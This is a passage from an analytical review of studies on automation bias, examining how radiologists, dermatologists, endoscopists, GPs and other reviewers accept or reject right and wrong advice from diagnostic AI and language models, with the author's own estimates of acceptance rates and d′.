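*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a much sharper contrast. Nine readers searched 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), once with a commercial AI and once without. Three were trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology experience, three were qualified radiologists and three were specialist neuroradiologists. The AI's errors were genuine, but the researchers picked ten scans on which it had raised false alarms. This selection made the AI look less accurate than it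 would in routine use, so its accuracy in the study can't be compared fairly with the readers'.

The trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spot where the AI raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For the qualified radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance, and for the neuroradiologists it stayed at 19. The trainees also recommended follow-up for 22 of the 30 false alarms with the AI, compared with 10 without it. On balance, they accepted 12 of the 20 false alarms they would have dismissed alone.

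But the trainees benefited most from the AI's right advice. Alone, they missed the aneurysm in 11 of 36 readings (12 aneurysms, each read by three trainees), and with the AI they missed none. The neuroradiologists had missed only two alone, so they had few misses for the AI to correct. The false alarms may have had little effect on them because they recognised the AI's mistakes, or because they paid little attention to it. They did read the scans 23% faster with the AI, which suggests that they made some use of it.

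To tell good judgement from stubbornness, we need to know how often readers accept right advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to estimate both rates for student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. The 94 participants each looked for fractures and other problems in up to three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a pool of 21. They answered first without AI, then after seeing the AI's heatmap, and finally after seeing its yes/no verdict. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, and the researchers did not introduce any of its errors deliberately.

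| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI was right: alone, then with its verdict | 44.3%, 57.3% | 50.5%, 65.2% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong: alone, then with its verdict | 59.0%, 49.4% | 68.6%, 64.3% |
| Right advice accepted in disagreements (estimate) | 23% | 30% |
| Wrong advice accepted in disagreements (estimate) | 16% | 6% |
| d′ in disagreements (estimate) | 0.25 | 1.0 |

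By these estimates, the qualified radiographers accepted correct advice more often and wrong advice less often than the students did. General wariness of AI can't explain both differences, because it would have made them accept less of either kind. Unlike the British screening readers, both groups were more accurate without the AI on the cases it got wrong than on those it got right, so their own readings were a useful check on its errors.

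The AI's overall accuracy was 57%, the same as the qualified radiographers' and higher than the students' 50%. The students were worse at telling right advice from wrong, which fits the idea that people judge advice badly when the AI is more accurate than they are, but they also knew less about X-rays. The estimates are rough because participants gave their unaided answers for each image but their final answers for each examination, and because the wrong-advice rates are based on 53 final answers from students and 39 from radiographers. Participants' unaided accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because over 40% of them took part on a phone.

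Experienced readers usually gain less from AI overall. In a Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, accuracy rose with AI from 75.8% to 78.9% for junior residents, from 76.1% to 80.4% for senior residents, and from 82.3% to 83.9% for consultants, though the consultants' gain could be due to chance. These figures cover both right and wrong AI advice. The consultants may have gained less because they had fewer mistakes to correct, because they rejected more of the AI's advice, or both.

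In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a mammogram's grade after seeing the AI's output gave a fairly even mix of two reasons: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Only in the first case did the resident gain new evidence from the image. When residents kept the grade but became more confident in it, they usually cited trust in the AI.

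### Readers who were more accurate than the AI

Radiologists were good at telling right AI advice from wrong in two studies, both with an AI that was less accurate than they were. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. For each woman, they saw the marks of a first reader, either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and could confirm the marks, dismiss them or add new ones. The AI alone classified 74.0% of breasts correctly, and the human first readers 84.5%. Nobody added deliberate errors to either set of marks.

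The second readers accepted 1,246 of 1,314 right first readings (95%) and 233 of 446 wrong ones (52%). Those rates give an all-case d′ of about 1.6, and 76% of the second readers' overrides were right. But the counts combine AI and human first readings. The second readers also gave no unaided judgement, so part of the d′ reflects their skill at reading mammograms. The published figures are also not fully consistent. According to these counts, 75% of all first readings were right, but an even mix of the AI and the human readers should have been right about 79% of the time.

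Sossavi and colleagues also compared AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI (odds ratio 2.14, margin of error 1.45 to 3.15). They attribute this mainly to second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% on tiny benign ones, but only 21% on benign lumps.

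That was probably because the second readers were warier of the AI in general, not because they were better at telling when it was wrong. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a human first reader had. Before the study, they had received a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, which gave them reason to be suspicious. They also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was. Their corrections still didn't make up for the AI's weakness. With the AI as first reader, the final decision was right 80.8% of the time, less often than the human first readers were on their own.

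*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. Seven radiologists examined 336 X-ray images from 48 children without AI, then again with AI at least eight weeks later. The AI had been trained on ordinary patients, and its errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. It was right on 74.8% of examinations, while the average radiologist was right on 83.4% alone and 90.7% with AI.

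Pauling and colleagues counted only disagreements in which at least five of the seven radiologists agreed with each other against the AI. There were 86, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). None of the 86 was an override, because the radiologists' answers came from the first round, before they had seen the AI's. The result shows that experts reading independently could expose many of a weaker AI's errors, including 52 missed fractures.

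In the second round, when the radiologists had the AI's advice, each switched to its answer on an average of 37.3 images, correctly on 30.9 and wrongly on 6.4. To turn these counts into acceptance rates, we also need to know how often the radiologist and the AI disagreed, which depends on how many errors they shared. If their errors were independent, then when the two disagreed, the average radiologist accepted about 73% of right advice and 13% of wrong advice, a d′ of 1.7. For any number of shared errors that fits the published counts, d′ is at least 1.6.

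Some of these switches probably had nothing to do with the AI. On average, each radiologist also corrected six mistakes that the AI had made too, even though its answer could only have encouraged her to keep the wrong one. From the counts, each radiologist can have shared at most 21 mistakes with the AI, so the radiologists corrected more than a quarter of these on the second reading. They must also have corrected some of their other mistakes without the AI's help, but the calculation counts those corrections as accepting right advice. The true d′ is therefore likely to be lower than 1.6, though the radiologists did resist most of the AI's wrong advice.

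### Readers who were less accurate than the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists who used it. For each chest X-ray, the AI estimated the probability of various conditions, and the radiologist gave her own probabilities and decisions. The researchers varied whether she saw the AI's estimates and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, including vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. They planted no errors in the AI's estimates. They scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

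Access to a more accurate AI didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though they moved their probabilities toward its estimates. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped when the radiologist was unsure and hurt when she was confident. Access to the clinical history did improve their assessments.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a hypothetical reader who combines evidence perfectly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own evidence, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimates as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

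Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a radiologist notices a faint shadow, recognises it as a fold of skin and puts the odds at 20 to 1 against disease. The AI gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of disease because of the same shadow. If this were independent evidence, she should lower her odds to 10 to 1. But she has already explained the shadow, which is the only reason for the AI's odds, so she should stay close to 20 to 1. If she moves to 14 to 1, she gives the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve but still moves too far. Over many such cases, she would lose accuracy by adjusting her odds towards those of an uncertain AI when she had good reason to be confident.

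Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a radiologist who gives the AI's estimates too little weight does no worse than she would alone, because she still gains something from them. She can do worse if she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap. They use this second error to explain the cases in which AI help made radiologists worse, and the model that included both errors fitted their data best.

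We can't calculate d′ from these results, because they sort cases by how confident the AI and the radiologist were, not by whether the AI was right. Still, some of the radiologists' difficulty looks like poor discrimination. If the AI's confident estimates were more reliable than its uncertain ones, the radiologists should have made better use of its stated confidence when deciding whether to follow its advice. The clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen, could give them a better basis for overriding it.

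The AI dates from 2019, and the study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. It scored both the AI and the radiologists against the judgments of other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate who should read each X-ray, given the cost of a radiologist's time. They find that for most patients, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's estimate properly with their own evidence, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who sees that estimate.

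## Dermatology and colonoscopy: when specialists switch to the AI's answer

Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but did not report how often the radiologists followed its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) reported both rates for dermatologists distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless moles.

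### Dermatologists with a more accurate AI

Twelve dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each judged 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining the skin. Each had a different set and knew that half of the photographs showed melanomas. They first answered alone. Later they saw the same photographs again, together with their own earlier answer, the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted by the researchers, and biopsies had established every diagnosis.

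The dermatologists were right 65.0% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 81.9% of the time. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) notes that neural networks frequently match or surpass dermatologists on photographs of this kind, unlike the chatbots in the nail study. With the AI's advice, the dermatologists were right 73.6% of the time, about halfway between the two scores. The results per 100 photographs were roughly as follows:

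| | AI right (82) | AI wrong (18) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dermatologist right alone (65)** | 55: they agreed | 10: conflict, switched to the AI's wrong answer in 39% |
| **Dermatologist wrong alone (35)** | 27: conflict, switched to the AI's right answer in 46% | 8: they agreed on the wrong answer |

Specialists switched to the AI's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ in disagreements of 0.18, barely above chance. The margins of error run from 33% to 58% for right advice and from 23% to 56% for wrong advice, so the true difference could easily be zero.

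Maron and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the AI being right more often than wrong, and partly to the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust it. We can use the table to separate these effects. The dermatologists changed their answer in about 44% of the conflicts. If they had switched in the same number of conflicts chosen at random, their accuracy would have been about 72.5%. Their judgement therefore contributed about one point of the 8.6-point improvement, and the rest came from switching to the answers of an AI that was usually right.

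Over all cases, the dermatologists' first answers agreed with 67% of the AI's right verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones, a d′ of 0.58. After they saw the advice, they agreed with 82% of the right verdicts and 66% of the wrong ones, and d′ fell slightly to 0.52. The threshold c moved much further, from −0.15 to −0.66, so seeing the AI's answer mainly made them readier to accept it. Their discrimination was already poor before they saw the advice, because they often misread the photographs and did somewhat worse on those the AI got wrong.

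The dermatologists were still too reluctant to switch, given how poorly they could tell right advice from wrong. Someone with a d′ of 0.18 would do best here by taking the AI's answer in every conflict, which would have brought the score to 82%. The dermatologists kept their own answer in more than half of the conflicts, and they were right in only about 30% of those cases.

### A clue they hardly used

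The AI's displayed confidence was a useful clue for the dermatologists. In the conflicts, it averaged 65.4% when the AI was right and 32.9% when the AI was wrong. The dermatologists' own confidence before they saw the advice was no help, averaging 60.8% in the conflicts where they were wrong and 63.2% in those where they were right.

The dermatologists paid some attention to the AI's number, which averaged 63.3% when they switched and 53.7% when they didn't. A dermatologist who had relied on it more would probably have told right advice from wrong much better. We can't calculate how much better, because the averages don't show how much the individual values overlapped.

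The dermatologists judged the photographs with AI advice in two batches of 50 and received their results after the first. In the second batch, they switched to right advice 52% of the time, up from 39%. Their rate of switching to wrong advice, estimated from the published counts, also rose, from roughly 35% to 42%. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they look more like a greater willingness to switch than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

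These results come from only twelve dermatologists, all co-authors of the paper. Maron and colleagues kept the group small so that everyone would take the task seriously, but co-authors may not behave like other dermatologists. Each saw only about ten cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted their correct answer, so one change of mind moved that person's switching rate in those cases by about ten percentage points. Depending on where the true rates lie within their margins of error, d′ could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.9.

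The photographs also made the task harder than everyday practice. They showed only moles that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the dermatologists didn't know the patient's age or medical history. The AI, a neural network that the researchers trained for the study in 2019 on other pictures from the same archive, would probably do worse on pictures from elsewhere. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) similarly criticizes reader studies in general because somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions, unlike those doctors see when patients arrive.

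A larger study, with a similar accuracy gap between dermatologists and AI, found a similar improvement. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) asked 37 dermatologists from seven countries whether they would biopsy a skin lesion. Those who received AI advice improved from 67.6% to 74.0% accuracy. The advice was right 83.3% of the time, so they closed about two fifths of the gap, compared with about half in the German study. Others received the same advice labelled as coming from people, and they improved by almost the same amount. The more experienced dermatologists were less likely to act on advice from either source. These results don't separate right from wrong advice, so the experienced dermatologists may have been better at recognising wrong advice or just less willing to change their minds.

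### Endoscopists and a polyp classifier

Specialists did much better in a colonoscopy study. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and tries to tell adenomas, which can become cancerous, from growths that are mostly harmless. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists from five countries judge 504 video clips, each showing one growth. Ten were experts with at least five years' experience, and the other eleven had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

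In the first session, the AI only drew a box around the growth. In the second, at least two weeks later, it also displayed "adenoma", "non-adenoma", or a message that it had no prediction or was still analysing, and this display could change from frame to frame. In both sessions, the endoscopists gave their own diagnosis and their confidence in it. In the second, they also recorded what they thought the AI's overall diagnosis was and how confident it seemed. The AI was a commercial product, GI Genius, and one of the researchers worked for the company that developed it.

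Reverberi and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. When the AI was right, its advice multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.48, which they call effectiveness. That would raise odds of 4 to 1 (80% right) to about 14 to 1 (93% right). When the AI was wrong, its advice multiplied those odds by 0.54, which they call safety. An endoscopist who would have got half of those growths right alone would get only 35% right after seeing the AI's answer.

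Dividing 1 by 0.54 gives 1.85, the factor by which wrong advice raised the odds of giving the AI's wrong answer. The endoscopists therefore felt a pull of 3.48 towards right advice and 1.85 towards wrong advice. From the four-way table for the German dermatologists, we can calculate the same two figures, and they come out at about 2.3 and 2.4. The AI pulled the dermatologists towards its wrong answers as strongly as towards its right ones. (The comparison is rough, because the colonoscopy figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between endoscopists and between growths, which tends to produce larger odds ratios.)

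Before collecting data, the colonoscopy researchers predicted that safety would be above 0.3. That is a lenient test, since the dermatologists, who could hardly tell right advice from wrong, would also have passed it with a safety of about 0.42.

The article doesn't give separate counts of switches to right and wrong advice. Its odds ratios and the number of disagreements suggest that d′ in disagreements was roughly between 0.8 and 1. This estimate may be too high, because some endoscopists will have corrected their own mistakes on second viewing without the AI's help.

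### How large was the AI's lead?

It is harder to say how far the AI was ahead of the endoscopists. They were right on 76.8% of the growths without advice and 80.2% with it. The AI was right on 84.9%, but that figure leaves out the growths for which the endoscopists thought it had given no clear answer, on average 71 of the 504.

If we count the AI's unclear answers as mistakes, its accuracy drops to 72.9%, below the endoscopists' 76.8%, where their own "uncertain" answers already count as mistakes. If we leave out uncertain answers on both sides, the endoscopists' accuracy rises to about 78%, and the AI leads by about seven points.

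| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 65.0% | 76.8% (78% without "uncertain" answers) |
| AI accuracy | 81.9% | 72.9% (84.9% without unclear answers) |
| Accuracy gap | 17 points | −4 points (7 without uncertain answers) |
| Share of disagreements in which they switched | 44% | 69% |
| Pull towards right advice (odds ratio) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Pull towards wrong advice (odds ratio) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

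By either count, the gap was much smaller than in the German study, and the endoscopists were much better at telling right advice from wrong. That fits the idea that experts judge advice badly when the AI is much more accurate than they are. But the endoscopists were also more willing to switch, although they had less reason to.

Reverberi and colleagues write in their summary that the endoscopists and the AI together outperformed either alone. Their figures support this only if the AI's unclear answers count as mistakes. The AI was 84.9% accurate on the growths where it gave a clear answer. This was higher than the 80.2% that the endoscopists reached with its help, though their figure covers all growths.

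### How the endoscopists chose when to switch

Reverberi and colleagues think the endoscopists behaved much as Bayes' rule recommends, giving more weight to whichever opinion seemed more reliable for that growth. Their evidence is that the endoscopists' confidence in themselves and in the AI was a good guide to who was right, and that the endoscopists used it.

| Confidence | Endoscopists right alone | AI right | Switched, by own confidence | Switched, by the AI's apparent confidence |
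|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

The first two columns of figures show that both kinds of confidence tracked accuracy. The endoscopists seem to have judged the AI's confidence from its behaviour, such as how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis and how often it showed none. Reverberi and colleagues compare this to noticing a colleague's hesitation.

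The last column is weaker evidence that they used this clue than it looks, because the endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session in which they gave their final diagnosis. Someone who had decided to keep her own answer might then have rated the AI as unsure. Her rating would also match the AI's accuracy partly because of her own skill at reading the video. Their own confidence doesn't have this problem, since they recorded it at least two weeks earlier, but it made much less difference to whether they switched. They switched in 60% of disagreements when they had been very sure and in about 70% when they had not.

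The German dermatologists had a clearer signal than the endoscopists, a number on the screen, but used it less. One possible reason is that the researchers displayed each dermatologist's earlier answer beside the AI's, and people may defend an answer they can see they gave. The endoscopists had to judge each growth afresh.

### Other reasons for the difference

The two studies differ in many ways besides the accuracy gap. The dermatologists were close to the limit of what they could see, getting 65% of their photographs right when a coin toss would have got half. The endoscopists read the video much better on their own, so they had more evidence to compare with the AI's answer. Specialists who read images poorly will usually also be far less accurate than the AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of having little evidence. To separate them, researchers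 would have to give the same specialists a better and a worse AI for the same cases.

The type of AI output may matter too. GI Genius could withhold a diagnosis, and withholding some of its weakest answers may have spared the endoscopists some bad advice. The dermatologists' AI gave a verdict on every photograph, even when its confidence was very low. The endoscopists also saw five times as many cases, which gave them more chances to learn how the AI behaved, although nobody told them whether their answers were right.

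The endoscopists and their AI had more trouble with the same cases than the dermatologists and theirs did, so shared difficulty doesn't explain the endoscopists' better results. If the endoscopists' errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 30% of growths. They disagreed on only about 17%, so both must often have been wrong about the same growth. The dermatologists disagreed with their AI on 37% of photographs, close to the 40% that independent errors would produce. The endoscopists were therefore good at deciding who was right when they and the AI disagreed, but many of the AI's errors caused no disagreement.

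Comparing experts with non-experts in the colonoscopy study avoids some of these problems, because both groups saw the same videos and had the same AI. The experts were already close to the AI in accuracy, while the non-experts started further behind and reached about the experts' unaided level with its help. The non-experts were better at telling right advice from wrong, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a wider gap made people worse judges of advice. The odds ratio for the advice's influence on non-experts was 3.65 when the advice was right and 1.59 when it was wrong. For experts, the figures were 3.22 and 2.22.

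Reverberi and colleagues explain this by how much harm each mistake could do. The experts were more willing than the non-experts to accept a wrong "adenoma" from the AI, which is the safer error, since a missed adenoma may turn into cancer. With the AI's help, the experts found more of the adenomas but did not get better at recognising harmless growths, while the non-experts improved at both. If this explanation is right, the experts accepted "adenoma" more readily but may have been just as good as the non-experts at spotting its errors. By contrast, the qualified radiographers in the previous section judged the AI's advice better than the students did, so expertise doesn't have a consistent effect.

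### Planted errors in skin diagnosis

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested what happens when an AI that has been helpful starts giving wrong answers. They first had 302 people from 41 countries sort skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were trainees or general practitioners. When the AI displayed its probability for each diagnosis, the participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, almost matching the AI's own average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses.

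In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers took some images where the AI had favoured the right diagnosis and swapped its probabilities so that it favoured a random wrong one. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with genuine advice and fell by 6.3 points with the altered advice. People at every level of experience were vulnerable to the altered advice, including those with more than ten years' practice.

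Three of the researchers (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler) call this result "a bit scary" in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*. They argue that anyone who trusts an AI enough to benefit from it will also be vulnerable when it fails. But the loss alone doesn't show that participants were bad at telling right advice from wrong.

The size of the loss suggests that participants resisted most of the planted errors. If they began at about the same accuracy as the first group, the 6.3-point loss means they gave up about one in ten of their right answers, and the 9.5-point gain with genuine advice means they corrected about a quarter of their wrong ones. They would then have told right advice from wrong better than the German dermatologists did. But that may only be because the researchers picked the wrong diagnoses at random, and a random diagnosis will often look implausible to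 someone who knows skin diseases.

When the AI disagreed with a participant's diagnosis, the participant typically kept it only if the AI's probabilities ranked it second or third. Tschandl and colleagues used the speed of a participant's first answer as a stand-in for confidence. When the AI contradicted them, experts changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they had been confident and 54% if they had not, though the margins of error overlap. Advice improved the experts' accuracy by about 13 points when they were unsure and made no clear difference when they were confident. The least experienced participants tended to accept contradicting advice even when they had been confident.

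In later work, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues studied AI that explains its diagnoses as a dermatologist might (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). The explanations increased the trust and confidence of the 116 clinicians who took part, according to the *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. That trust could apply to the AI's wrong diagnoses as much as to its right ones.

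Disagreement with an AI can also make specialists look harder. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), researchers tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. The dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. They were also 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't. The extra looking is some evidence that specialists keep examining a case after an AI has given its answer, at least when they know researchers are tracking their eyes.

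### General practitioners

Doctors without specialist training may benefit more than specialists from an AI's help, and perhaps also be harmed more by its mistakes. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of ten studies. With AI help, medical staff outside dermatology recognised 79% of skin cancers instead of 66%, and 81% of harmless lesions instead of 70%. Dermatologists improved less, from 82% to 87% for cancers and from 79% to 87% for harmless lesions. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how often either group followed wrong advice.

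Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, looked at wrong advice separately. They asked 50 British general practitioners (GPs) to diagnose ten skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was wrong for two of the lesions, calling a cancer benign and a benign lesion malignant.

When the advice was wrong, the share of right diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%. For the cancer, the share of GPs who chose the right plan for the patient fell from 76% to 46%. The paper's best-known figure, that only 10% of GPs correctly disagreed with the wrong advice, counts the five GPs whom Micocci and colleagues classed as "resilient" because their score from the two misleading lesions was above zero. It is easy to mistake for the share of final diagnoses on those lesions that were right, which was higher.

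By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the GPs on balance gave up 24 of their 46 right answers (52%) when the advice was wrong and corrected about 66 of their 174 wrong answers (38%) when it was right. They seem to have followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would put them below chance at telling the two apart. But there were only two misleading cases, which the researchers had modified to create a conflict, so the result may reflect those lesions more than GPs in general. The participants also knew they were in a simulation. The five resilient GPs were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly and were more confident in dermatology, so they may have relied on their own better readings.

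### An AI in daily use

Dermatologists in British hospitals already work alongside an AI that detects more skin cancers than they do. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that an AI called DERM assessed at one hospital trust in north-west England, starting in November 2024. Among the 353 lesions that were biopsied and had a visible AI diagnosis, DERM identified 95.3% of the cancers, while the dermatologists who saw the patients identified 88.5%.

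But DERM achieved this by raising many false alarms. It recognised only 21% of the harmless lesions, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. We calculate from these figures that DERM was right on about 52% of the biopsied lesions and the dermatologists on about 73%. DERM was better at detecting cancers, which is what its makers designed it for, but less accurate overall.

The dermatologists could see DERM's diagnosis, and many of them evidently didn't follow it. DERM classified 79% of the harmless lesions as cancerous and the dermatologists only 39%, so they must have rejected at least half of its false alarms. By the same reasoning, they must have agreed with at least 88% of its correct cancer diagnoses. Together, these rates give an all-case d′ of at least 1.2 for its cancer diagnoses.

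Most of this could be skill at diagnosing skin lesions, because nobody recorded what the dermatologists would have decided without the AI. The dermatologists also examined the patient in person, while DERM had only images and the patient's recorded history. The figures cover only lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy, so they leave out false alarms that a dermatologist dismissed without a biopsy and any cancers that one dismissed by mistake.

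At this hospital trust, DERM can't discharge a patient until a dermatologist has reviewed the case remotely. In 311 such reviews where DERM had given a diagnosis, the dermatologists sent 80 patients to the clinic. Four of them had skin cancers that DERM had classified as benign. If we count only cancers, one referral in twenty was right, so the reviews were worth the extra appointments only if missing a skin cancer is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

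## Expert review of language-model answers

The AI systems in the dermatology and colonoscopy studies mostly gave a verdict, sometimes with a percentage. A language model also gives reasons. For a patient with chest pain, it may name a diagnosis, list the findings that support it and explain why two alternatives are less likely. A doctor can then check the reasons as well as the diagnosis, and may notice a misquoted blood test result even if she would never have thought of the diagnosis herself.

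*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes explanations as an advantage because they can help a physician verify a suggested diagnosis. But wrong answers come with explanations too, so explanations help experts tell right answers from wrong ones only if those for wrong answers are less convincing on average. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language leads people to accept more wrong answers, but found no study that had tested this directly.

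In most experiments with written advice, the reviewers weren't specialists in the subject, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Participants needed a medical degree and a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but they didn't have to be specialists. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were error-free for half the physicians and contained errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases for the rest. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

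| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores cover all six cases. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the second group diagnosed roughly 54% to 62% of those cases correctly, down from 90%. If the wrong advice had no effect on the 30% of physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT, and so hadn't read it, the drop among those who did was about 41 to 52 points.

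Automation bias can't be the whole explanation for the lower scores, although the trial report attributes them to it, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. A physician who would have solved 70% of the three cases alone, and who rejected every planted error, would still have scored about 20 points below colleagues with error-free advice. Without a group that worked unaided, we can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the missing benefit of correct advice, or calculate d′. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests that fatigue, diffusion of responsibility and overconfidence in technology may all contribute to automation bias, but the scores don't show which of these contributed here.

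A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The general accuracy figure could only change how readily physicians accepted recommendations overall, but the traffic light could help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones if it turned red more often on the wrong ones. Physicians in this group saw both, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

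*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* included specialists. The language models diagnosed rare blood diseases about as accurately as the physicians. The models' lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers markedly reduced the benefit. As in mammography, the specialists may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

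### Recognising an error and acting on it

A reviewer can notice that an AI is wrong without changing her own answer. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured reviewers' agreement with an AI separately from changes to their own scores. EduPanel uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives written reasons for each score. Twelve people, whom the paper calls experts, first scored 12 videos alone. All had a degree and teaching experience, but they didn't have to be specialists in the videos' subjects, which ranged from biology to computer science. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

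The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the reviewers to "verify, don't copy", but didn't tell them about the changes. The analysis compares 26 of these planted errors with 80 scores the AI got right or nearly right.

Reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the right outputs. If we count every other response as acceptance, the all-case d′ is about 1.1. The area under the curve was 0.77, meaning a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a right output 77% of the time. Reviewers noticed bigger errors more often, catching 29% of those two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

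So the reviewers could tell right outputs from wrong ones fairly well. But the errors were planted, and Dong and colleagues had kept only those that a reviewer could verify from the video, dropping any that required outside knowledge. The AI was also not clearly more accurate than the reviewers. Measured against the reviewers' own consensus, its average error was 0.85 points, compared with 0.87 for the median reviewer.

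The reviewers revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a wrong output and 17% after seeing a right one. They seem to have recognised many errors, and they may have responded correctly even when they left their own scores unchanged. Someone who spots an error in the AI's score has no reason to change her own, so her score looks the same as if she had ignored the AI.

When the AI's output contained a planted error, 17% of the scores that reviewers revised moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. These were about 11 of all 312 scores, or under 4%. When the output was right, reviewers usefully adopted the AI's view in 16% of 960 scores. By this calculation, they followed right outputs at more than four times the rate of wrong ones, although they seldom followed either.

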